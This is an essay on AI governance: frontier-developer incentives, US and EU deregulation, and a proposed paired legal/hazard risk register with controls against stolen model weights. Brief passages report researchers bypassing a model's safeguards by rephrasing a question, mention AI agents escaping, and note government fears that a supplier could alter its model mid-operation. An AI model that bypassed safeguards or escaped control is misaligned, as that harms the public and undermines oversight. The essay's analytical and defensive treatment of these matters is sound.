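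Suppose two developers face the same choice between testing a new model thoroughly and cutting corners to release it sooner. The table gives invented figures for one developer's profit, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests thoroughly | 10 | 3 |
| Developer cuts corners | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both do it and earn $6 billion, although both would earn $10 billion if they tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law can solve it by penalising companies that cut corners, but even when the rival tests, testing is more profitable only if the expected penalty exceeds $2 billion. SB 53's $1 million fine is far too small. The AI Act's maximum fine, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, is also too small.

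The law's prospects improve if a developer would earn only $9 billion by cutting corners while its rival tests, perhaps because customers prefer the tested model. Each developer would then rather test if its rival does, but still fears being the only one to test. Rasmusen calls this kind of situation an assurance game. On these figures, a developer should test if it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will. A law that required both to publish their test results could raise each developer's confidence above that level, even with a very small fine.

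It isn't clear whether frontier developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic won't commit to its industry-wide recommendations unless others follow them. One would expect this in an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same explanation for not committing.

The state laws provide only limited assurance because each developer sets its own thresholds. The laws make it harder for a rival to hide a lack of testing, but they don't stop it from testing less.

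A law that binds some developers but not others could increase the pressure to rush safety work. If covered companies spent an extra month testing while an exempt rival caught up, they would have a stronger reason to rush the next model. Anthropic's proposal would exempt companies below certain levels of AI revenue and research spending, which protects small firms but could leave out a fast-growing competitor. A developer can watch for this by comparing its rivals' release dates and published test results before and after a law takes effect.

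## How companies read deregulation

Since January 2025, governments have also withdrawn, delayed and tried to override AI laws. A company might conclude from such a move that compliance will get cheaper, that nobody can tell which rules will apply next year, or that its rivals can now be less careful. A repeal does not change how dangerous the company's models are unless someone relaxes their safeguards.

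### What governments loosened

| Move | What it did or would do | Frontier safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's revocation of President Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Ended the 2023 order | Ended a duty to report safety tests to the federal government |
| President Trump's order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Set up lawsuits and funding limits against states | None removed so far |
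| New York's changes to the RAISE Act, March 2026 | Rewrote the law before it took effect | Dropped a ban on unreasonably risky releases; maximum fines are a tenth of those in the 2025 bill |
| Colorado's AI Act, delayed in 2025 and replaced in May 2026 | Narrowed rules on decisions such as hiring and lending | None affected |
| The EU's Digital Omnibus, proposed in late 2025 | Would delay rules for "high-risk" uses of AI | None delayed; enforcement began on schedule in August 2026 |
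| The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Would override some state rules for developers | Would affect much of what the state laws require |

Only the first of these moves ended a frontier safety requirement that was already in force. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to share safety information with the government. After the order was rescinded, OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give federal testers access to their models under voluntary agreements signed in 2024.

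State AI laws remain enforceable after Trump's December 2025 executive order because a president can't cancel a state law. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that they stay in force unless a court or Congress acts. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make the states that passed them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

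The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticises Colorado's law and doesn't mention SB 53. But the Commerce Department's list must include any law that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53 works mainly through disclosure, so either measure could affect it.

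The agencies have been slow. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that three measures due on 11 March, including the Commerce Department's list, had not appeared. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

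Colorado's AI law was the first state AI law that the federal government challenged in court. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, xAI sued in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law would in effect make companies consider race, sex and religion. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. Because the dispute was about discrimination, frontier developers could learn little from it about catastrophic risk, but they did learn that a state might back down under pressure.

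The European proposal is also easy to misread. In the AI Act, "high-risk" refers to sensitive uses such as hiring, while the frontier duties apply to models with systemic risk. In December 2025, Greenberg Traurig's *2026 Outlook* (2025) described a possible delay of up to a year for the high-risk rules. A manager who saw only a headline about a delay to the AI Act might have postponed work that was due in August 2026.

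Congress has come closer to changing the frontier rules, but hasn't done so. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

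Their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in November Trahan called for a "floor" instead, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois might then keep its yearly audit. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes the floor more likely to survive there.

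Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). On balance, frontier developers in the United States gained duties in 2026, even though much of the news was about removing them.

### Cheaper compliance

The White House's main argument for overriding state laws is the cost of complying with 50 different sets of rules, which it says is hardest on start-ups. Large developers had made a similar case months earlier. In its March 2025 submission to the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills could slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. It proposed relief from state rules for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google's submission asked for national rules on frontier models instead of differing state ones. Meta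 set up a political committee in September 2025 to support state candidates friendly to AI, and complained of inconsistent regulation.

The argument is strong for a company whose products fall under many kinds of state law. States have passed hundreds of AI laws, on subjects from election deepfakes to chatbots for children, and a company that sells a general-purpose assistant may have to follow many of them.

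The argument for a single federal law is weaker for the frontier laws, because the three states' versions are so similar and start-ups are exempt from the most extensive duties. A federal law of equal strength would save a frontier developer some filing and legal advice. Larger savings would require weakening the duties as well as making them uniform.

Not all advocates of light regulation object to the cost of compliance. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, so a company's lobbying is a poor guide to how its managers will score the same law a year later.

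Reducing compliance work could even help safety if researchers got their time back. In the earlier example of a developer with 200 safety staff, repeal would free up the equivalent of 10 full-time jobs. But if the company also let go the 15 testers it had hired because of the law, it would end up with less safety work than before the repeal.

### Rules that might not last

A company may also read deregulation as a sign that the rules are unstable. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) described companies' uncertainty in March, when the Commerce Department's list was still expected within days. In JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026), lawyers advised companies to identify which of their duties a federal challenge could affect and to be ready to adapt if a court suspended a law in one state, but they did not advise companies to stop complying.

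Waiting to prepare for a new AI law can save a company money or put it in breach, depending on whether the law takes effect as planned. Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, then on 30 June, and then the governor signed a replacement that starts in January 2027. A company that waited would have saved the money it took to build procedures for duties that never applied. A frontier developer that waited to comply with California's SB 53 would have been in breach since January 2026.

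Uncertainty about whether a law will survive weakens some duties more than others. Suppose the illustrative developer from the scoring example does no business in Europe and spends $2 million a year publishing its framework and reports. If it stopped publishing and SB 53 survived, California would certainly notice, and the finding would cost the company $200 million. Stopping would make financial sense only if the company were more than 99 per cent sure that the law was about to fall.

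The security controls on the company's model weights are harder to see from outside. If California has a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering the gap, the same $200 million becomes an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the company thinks there is an even chance that Congress will override the law, the expected cost falls to $5 million. Controls that cost $7 million a year would then no longer be worth having on legal grounds, though the company would still publish a framework that promised them.

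That is a prediction from invented figures, and no published evidence shows a frontier developer doing this. It suggests that uncertainty is least likely to weaken compliance with the duty to file documents, so an outsider who checked only whether companies were still filing could miss weaker compliance with other duties.

### Losing a rule that also binds rivals

Anthropic is the clearest public example of a company that treats missing regulation as a safety problem. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced much of this with a split between what Anthropic would do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also added an appendix of commitments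 related to competitors.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. Catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

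In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic staff member writing in a personal capacity expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. The staff member also pointed out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The change was therefore consistent with the policy's terms, though people who had taken the pause as a firm promise had some reason to feel misled.

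It would be wrong to conclude that deregulation caused the change. Anthropic's legal duties were growing, since SB 53 had just come into force and New York's governor had signed the first RAISE Act. No federal law had ever required its competitors to pause, and only the prospect of one had faded. Commercial pressure would also explain the change, and a company under such pressure would probably give the same public reasons. Because the policy is voluntary, Anthropic could easily revise it, and had done so three more times by the end of May.

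Anthropic's position on preemption follows from the same reasoning. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. These include independent evaluation, fines that scale with global revenue and some way to block dangerous models. Even then, Anthropic argues, Congress should override state laws only for the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and following the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws.

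OpenAI's 2025 proposal offered companies relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. Anthropic would keep the state rules until something stricter replaced them. Anthropic's approach would cost both Anthropic and its rivals more, but a developer that already pays for extensive testing has less to lose from a law that requires it.

The invented assurance game between two developers shows how a repeal could change a company's behaviour even if its view of the danger stays the same. Each developer gains by testing thoroughly only if it is more than 75 per cent sure its rival will do the same. If a disclosure law kept that confidence at 80 per cent and repeal lowered it to 60, both would stop testing thoroughly.

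Developers can sometimes coordinate without a law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. The pledges suggest that companies don't always become less cautious when legislation stalls. But they came after a researcher's widely read resignation and a summer in which AI agents escaped, and nothing obliges the companies to keep them once public attention fades.

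### Repeal in the register

Suppose California repeals SB 53 while the illustrative developer's security controls are still unfinished. The legal department can close its entry for the fine, because the company no longer faces a fine under that law.

| | SB 53 in force | Repealed, safeguards kept | Repealed, safeguards lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected SB 53 fine per year | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
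| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Score for the fine | 2 | Entry closed | Entry closed |
| Score for the catastrophe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Repeal alone removes the fine but does not change the expected harm. If the company lets its safeguards lapse and the chance of catastrophe doubles, expected harm rises by $100 million a year, which is 2,000 times the $50,000 fine it no longer faces. An increase in the chance from 0.1 to 0.10005 per cent would be enough to cancel out the saving.

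The risk matrix would not show any of this, because both probabilities fall in its lowest likelihood band. Managers comparing this year's register with last year's would see one fewer risk and no increase in the others.

Repeal looks more valuable if the company counts the wider legal costs of a breach, which came to about $10 million a year. But part of that cost would remain, because California could still sue under older, more general laws, which the FRONTIER Act would also leave in place. If the company sells in Europe, the same unfinished controls still expose it to an expected fine of $75 million a year under the AI Act.

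A company with no European business has a weaker reason to keep the safeguards. Suppose they cost $30 million a year to run, and the company could pay at most $20 billion after a catastrophe. Letting the safeguards lapse would add $20 million a year to its expected damages, but leave it $10 million a year better off overall. People outside the company would bear another $80 million a year in expected uncompensated losses.

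### Repeal as evidence about the danger

The repeal of a safety law is some evidence that the danger isn't real, as a company might argue, but it is weak evidence if legislators would be almost as likely to repeal the law either way. Suppose the company puts the chance that the hazard is severe at 10 per cent, and thinks the probability of repeal is 0.35 if the hazard is severe and 0.4 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a repeal should lower the company's estimate only to about 9 per cent.

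| Chance of repeal if the hazard is severe | Chance of repeal if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 1% |

If all the expected harm came from the severe case, the drop to 9 per cent would reduce it from $100 million to about $89 million a year. A company that took the drop as permission to remove its safeguards, and so doubled the chance of catastrophe, would raise the expected harm to about $177 million a year.

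The bottom rows of the table describe legislators who would almost never repeal the law if the hazard were severe. Such legislators would have to look at evidence about the hazard and be willing to act on it. Suppose five years of audits and incident reports turned up nothing serious, and Illinois then repealed its law on a motion from the legislator who first proposed it. A developer should take that repeal seriously as evidence that the hazard is not severe, especially if the auditors had seen information from other companies that the developer could not see.

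None of the loosening so far looks like that. The Conference Board attributes the revocation of Biden's order to concerns that the order stifled innovation, and notes that the incoming administration had signalled the revocation during the transition. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) begins "As expected". If Trump would have revoked the order regardless of the science, the revocation belongs in the top row of the table, and a developer should have left its estimate unchanged.

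The reasons given in the December 2025 order are competition with other countries, the burden of differing state laws and objections to rules on discrimination. They include no finding about the safety of frontier models. Officials' remarks are also poor evidence of safety risk. Lau and colleagues report that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026 and, on the 29th of that month, signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with leading AI executives. A developer that adjusted its estimate of safety risk after each event would have had roughly the same estimate at the end of September as at the start.

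Repeal could even be a sign of greater danger. If more capable models bring in more money, companies may lobby harder against safety laws just as the hazard grows. A government that fears losing a race might also loosen its rules because it thinks the technology is powerful. In either case, repeal would be more likely when the hazard was severe, so companies should raise their estimate of it.

### Federal intervention in a year of deregulation

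While the Trump administration was trying to remove state AI laws, it restricted Anthropic twice. Neither restriction came from a frontier safety law. A company that had lowered its risk score for government action after the December order would have been unprepared for both.

The first dispute began over contract terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

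Version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect on the day of that meeting, though no published evidence connects the two events. Within one week, Anthropic gave up a general promise to pause and risked its government business to keep two specific limits, which shows how hard it is to describe a company as simply becoming more or less strict.

On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations if the company thought its limits were being crossed. This concern about the supplier's reliability is separate from the risk that Claude might cause a catastrophe for the public.

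On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also says the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation.

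On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would. Morse's reason is that the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

In June, the Commerce Department intervened over what a model could do. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House.

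Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was judging the danger. The controls had ended by late October. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors at that time that the controls could return.

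A developer could learn far more about danger from an export control on a named model, or from an alert by the EU's scientific panel, than from a general law, but it would need to see the evidence. If the published accounts are right, the evidence in this case was one method of bypassing one model's safeguards. That gave Anthropic a reason to fix the weakness and look for similar ones, but gave other developers only a slight reason to raise their estimates of danger.

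The federal government has also been examining frontier models before release. Anthropic's prospectus mentions a White House framework for this, and in September a watchdog group sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Company lawyers can't easily turn an unpublished review into a list of duties, so the people who understand the models may have more influence over the response than they have under SB 53.

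Anthropic lost customers because of both interventions, but the two call for opposite responses. Anthropic could have avoided the Pentagon's designation by dropping limits on how customers use Claude, and it might have avoided the export controls by making Fable's safeguards harder to get around. A register might list both under "government action", and a manager who saw only the lost revenue could not tell whether the company needed fewer restrictions or better ones.

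## Recording the legal exposure and the hazard together

A company can avoid confusing compliance risk with safety risk by keeping two linked entries for each law. The legal entry records what the company would lose by breaking the law, and the hazard entry records the harm that legislators wanted to prevent, so closing one doesn't close the other. No frontier developer has published a register that works this way, so the design is a proposal.

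### Two entries and one control

The two entries need separate impact scales. The legal scale measures the company's own losses in dollars. The hazard scale covers deaths, serious injuries and damage to other people's property, whether or not the company would have to pay for them. Its bands should rise in tenfold steps with no upper limit, so that a far larger disaster always gets a higher score.

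The company could use SB 53's thresholds to decide which hazards to analyse individually, however unlikely they seem. These would be hazards that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The company could then no longer screen them out because of a low score on a risk matrix.

Managers should rank the two entries in separate lists and shouldn't add their scores together, because a 10 for lost money and a 5 for lost lives aren't on the same scale. The board should see the top of both lists.

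The general counsel can own the legal entry, but the hazard entry needs a safety owner, a senior person outside the legal department who understands the danger. Dividing ownership this way can blur responsibility. Schuett quotes a common criticism of the three lines model, that when several people are in charge "no one really is". Both entries should therefore refer to the same control, and one named engineer should be responsible for building it. The lawyer and the safety owner can then disagree about how urgent the control is without either assuming that the other is building it.

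### A pair of entries for stolen weights

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a public database, lists the subjects a safety framework must cover. One is how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders. The developer in this example has promised strict controls on copying but hasn't finished them. Its two entries might look like this, with the same invented figures as before.

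| Field | Legal entry | Hazard entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The promised controls are unfinished | The promised controls are unfinished |
| Event | California finds that the company broke its own framework | A thief copies the weights, removes the safeguards and attacks power grids |
| Consequence | A fine of up to $1 million, and about $200 million in legal fees, settlements and lost customers | Deaths, injuries and about $100 billion in damage, mostly outside the company |
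| Yearly chance | 5% | 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1% |
| Expected yearly cost | About $10 million | $100 million, with a range of $10 million to $1 billion |
| Owner | General counsel | Safety owner |
| Response | Finish the controls; don't weaken the promise without the safety owner's agreement | Finish the controls; until then, keep the newest weights on isolated machines |
| Indicator | Promised controls that are past their deadline | People or AI agents who can copy the weights alone |
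| Close the entry when | The duty ends and no past breach can still cost money | The company no longer holds weights that could do this much harm |

A company that counted only its own losses would pay up to $30 million a year for the controls. The two entries show that the controls would prevent about $110 million a year in expected losses, including $80 million in uncompensated losses to outsiders. Shareholders still have no financial reason to pay to prevent those outside losses, but managers can see them when they set the budget.

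The two indicators can also change independently. Suppose a thief copied the weights and did nothing with them for a month. SB 53 requires a company to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a company that tracked only its California reporting duty would record no change that month, although the danger would have risen greatly. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report the same theft.

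The entries need different timetables too. SB 53 requires a review of the framework at least once a year, which is often enough for the legal entry unless the law changes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A yearly review of the hazard could miss three releases, so the safety owner should review that entry before each release.

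### What a change in the law should trigger

When a new law passes, someone should check whether the company has a control for the harm the law covers. For example, a developer that built its register around SB 53 and then signed the Code of Practice would have to check whether it has a control for harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention. If the company concludes that its models can't cause the harm, the safety owner should write down the evidence.

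Companies seem to need clearer triggers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies still lacked measurable thresholds and clear rules for when to add safeguards.

| Change | Legal entry | Hazard entry |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature passes a new law | Open an entry | Look for a control; open an entry if the register has none for this harm |
| California changes its definition of a frontier model | Check whether SB 53 still applies | No change |
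| California accepts a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own | Change the deadline and the recipient | No change |
| A federal contract strictly conflicts with SB 53 | Record which duties no longer apply | Check whether the contract also removes a safeguard |
| A legislature repeals a law, or Congress overrides it | Close the entry once no past breach can cost money | Keep the entry open and review the estimate |
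| A regulator restricts a particular model | Record the restriction | Ask for the evidence and test the model again |

Three of these changes could happen without any repeal. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on reporting incidents. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a company could lose a legal duty by signing a contract, without any news report to alert its safety team.

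After a repeal, the legal department can stop work that exists only to satisfy the law. Removing a safeguard should require the safety owner's written approval, and "the law no longer requires it" shouldn't count as a reason. Legal work and safeguards can be hard to tell apart. If California repealed SB 53, for example, the lawyers could stop sending officials the regular summaries of risks from internal use, but the tests behind those summaries would still be a safeguard.

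A company could base the approval form on explanations it already has to write. SB 53 requires a published justification for any material change to a framework, and the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of that part of the Code, calls for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. If the duty to publish these reasons ended, the company could keep writing them for its board.

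### Three proposed indicators

The indicators below are proposals, and the thresholds are starting points that no company is known to have tested.

| Proposed indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| People or AI agents who can copy a model's full weights without a second person's approval | One or more | Tell the safety owner the same day and remove the access within a week |
| Time taken to notice a staged theft of dummy weights | More than one hour | Fix the monitoring and repeat the exercise; tell the board after two failures in a row |
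| Safeguards removed or weakened within 90 days after a legal duty ends | One without the safety owner's approval, or more than three with it | Restore the unapproved one; have internal audit review the approved ones |

The indicator for copying follows a practice from safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A rule that no single person can take the weights is similar, and an auditor can check it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

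The staged theft would reveal little if managers warned the monitoring team beforehand. The count of removed safeguards would miss safeguards that weaken slowly, for instance because the company doesn't replace a tester who leaves. The safety owner would have to check for these separately.

### Double materiality

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive already requires large companies to apply "double materiality". White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains that this means reporting their effects on people and the planet as well as the sustainability risks to their own business. Companies must report a subject if it is important on either count, so one whose factory seriously pollutes a river must report the pollution even if it expects no fine or lawsuit.

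A recent amendment narrowed the directive's scope. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, the directive had covered listed companies and any company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. It now covers EU companies only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The amendment entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. A company with 400 employees and €100 million in turnover was within the old scope but is outside the new one, though its effects on other people have not changed. If it kept linked entries, it would close the entry for the reporting duty and leave the entry for the pollution open.

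In July 2026 the European Commission adopted simpler reporting standards that require fewer pieces of data but keep the two-way test, known as double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. The standards then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which could reject them (EFRAG, *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS*). The Commission kept the test during a campaign to cut paperwork, which suggests that EU officials didn't think it was the main source of the burden.

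A large American developer could fall within the directive if it earned more than €450 million in the EU and had a big enough subsidiary or branch there. But the directive requires a public report on a company's whole environmental and social record. It wouldn't give the risk of stolen weights an owner, a control or an indicator inside the company.

### The Code's roles and Robinson and Ginns's proposals

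The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closer to this, because signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk and describe the arrangement in their frameworks. They must also have someone, such as a head of internal audit, provide assurance that their risk processes work. The company's management body oversees whether the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Staff who assess risks should be independent enough to do so without bias. The Code suggests anonymous surveys as one way to find out whether employees feel able to raise concerns.

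A signatory should therefore already have most of what a hazard entry needs. The Code doesn't cover how a company records its exposure to fines, so the company would have to add its own link between the hazard entry and the legal entry. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' own frameworks with international standards and found that most didn't clearly commit the developer to giving the people responsible enough resources.

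In *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, Ben Robinson and James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, propose a broader reform. According to a summary that GPT-4o wrote for the newsletter *Pascal's Chatbot Q&As*, they found risk management at these companies ad hoc and fragmented. They recommend a central risk team under a chief risk officer, regular reports to the board, and a formal statement of how much risk the company will accept. Each company would also publish or submit a yearly "resilience statement" showing that its risk management works, pay for an external audit, and give staff a protected channel for raising concerns. They want governments to make much of this compulsory.

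Their proposal mainly covers who oversees risk, while linked entries affect what information those people receive. The two would work well together, because a chief risk officer who received only legal entries could run an excellent process and still miss the harm to outsiders, and a hazard entry would achieve little if nobody senior read it.

### Extra work

Laws that name the same hazard can share one hazard entry, which reduces the paperwork. The three state laws all cover weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and the EU's Code covers similar risks plus manipulation, so there are 13 combinations of a law and a hazard. Recording a separate legal entry and hazard entry for each combination would take 26 entries. With shared hazard entries, the company needs only eight, four for the laws and four for the hazards.

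The regulators also allow some sharing. Under the Code, signatories needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. In *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards*, the law firm Arendt writes that the EU's revised standards let a company reach a conclusion about a whole topic without assessing every individual effect, but warns that fewer disclosures won't necessarily mean a lighter assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and SB 53, so developers already have a model for covering both in one document.

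This objection mostly fails for large developers. The remaining work takes the safety owner's time, and a company that can't spare it has too little staff time for safety, which is a more serious problem than a flawed register.

### Records that plaintiffs can obtain

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. If a thief used the stolen weights to attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would ask early on for a hazard entry that gave the chance of catastrophe and described the controls as unfinished.

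SB 53 gives the company little protection from disclosure in a lawsuit. Its public records exemption stops people from getting the company's reports from the state, but it doesn't create a privilege that would stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copies.

Keeping the entries separate helps a little because attorney-client privilege can protect a lawyer's advice about the company's legal exposure, and that advice is easier to protect if it isn't mixed with engineering notes. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the company couldn't hide the unfinished controls by sending the hazard entry to a lawyer.

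Developers have to keep many of these records anyway. A developer that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the redacted information for five years. Signatories to the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and must be able to show the AI Office the key decisions in their risk assessments.

Good records can also help a defendant. A company that wrote down a danger, paid for a fix and kept to its timetable has evidence that it took care, which could decide a negligence case. A record is damaging when it shows that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. Staff should write down what they know, how sure they are and what the company decided, without alarm or reassurance that they can't support.

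The objection is still partly right. A company that keeps frank entries and then fails to act on them will be worse off in court than one that kept vague entries. Victims would benefit from that, and managers could be more likely to act because of the legal risk. Lawyers could also respond to that risk by making the entries vague, and no published evidence shows which effect would be stronger at an AI company.

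### False precision

Nobody can measure a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the $100 billion figure is no better established. Once the numbers are in a register, managers may forget how they were estimated.

Managers can often make a decision without a precise estimate. Suppose the controls would cost $30 million a year and remove both risks. They would save $10 million in expected legal costs, so they are worth buying if they also prevent at least $20 million in expected harm. With $100 billion at stake, they do so if the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. The safety owner therefore has to defend only the judgement that the chance is at least that high, not the specific estimate of 0.1 per cent. Most, but not all, of the range in the hazard entry is above one in 5,000, and the entry should include that caveat.

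The method works less well for choosing between hazards. If the company could afford to reduce only one risk, either stolen weights or loss of control, and both estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten, managers couldn't rely on the estimates to choose, so the objection holds in this case. They would do better to compare how quickly each hazard is growing, which safeguards are missing and how much each fix would cost.

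### A safety owner who can't stop a release

The most serious problem is that a safety owner may have no power over the decisions that matter. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) published scores for five developers in July 2025. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. xAI had the highest score for naming an owner for each key risk (75 per cent) but the lowest for having a clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead (10 per cent). The scores predate xAI's final framework.

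Giving the safety owner a veto would solve this, but someone who is blamed for disasters and gets no credit for useful products has a reason to refuse too often. A compromise is to stop a release automatically when a hazard exceeds its limit, unless the chief executive overrides the limit in writing and tells the board why. Internal auditors could then review the overrides. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of this kind, which cover release decisions and escalation, as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models.

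This objection stands because a register can't stop the chief executive from overriding the limit every time, and only a board willing to oppose the overrides could.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would cover a safety owner who was overruled and reported the danger to the Attorney General, but a repeal of the whole law would end those protections. California's general whistleblower law would remain, but it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and removing a safeguard might no longer break any law. A safety owner who refused to approve the removal would therefore have less protection after a repeal.
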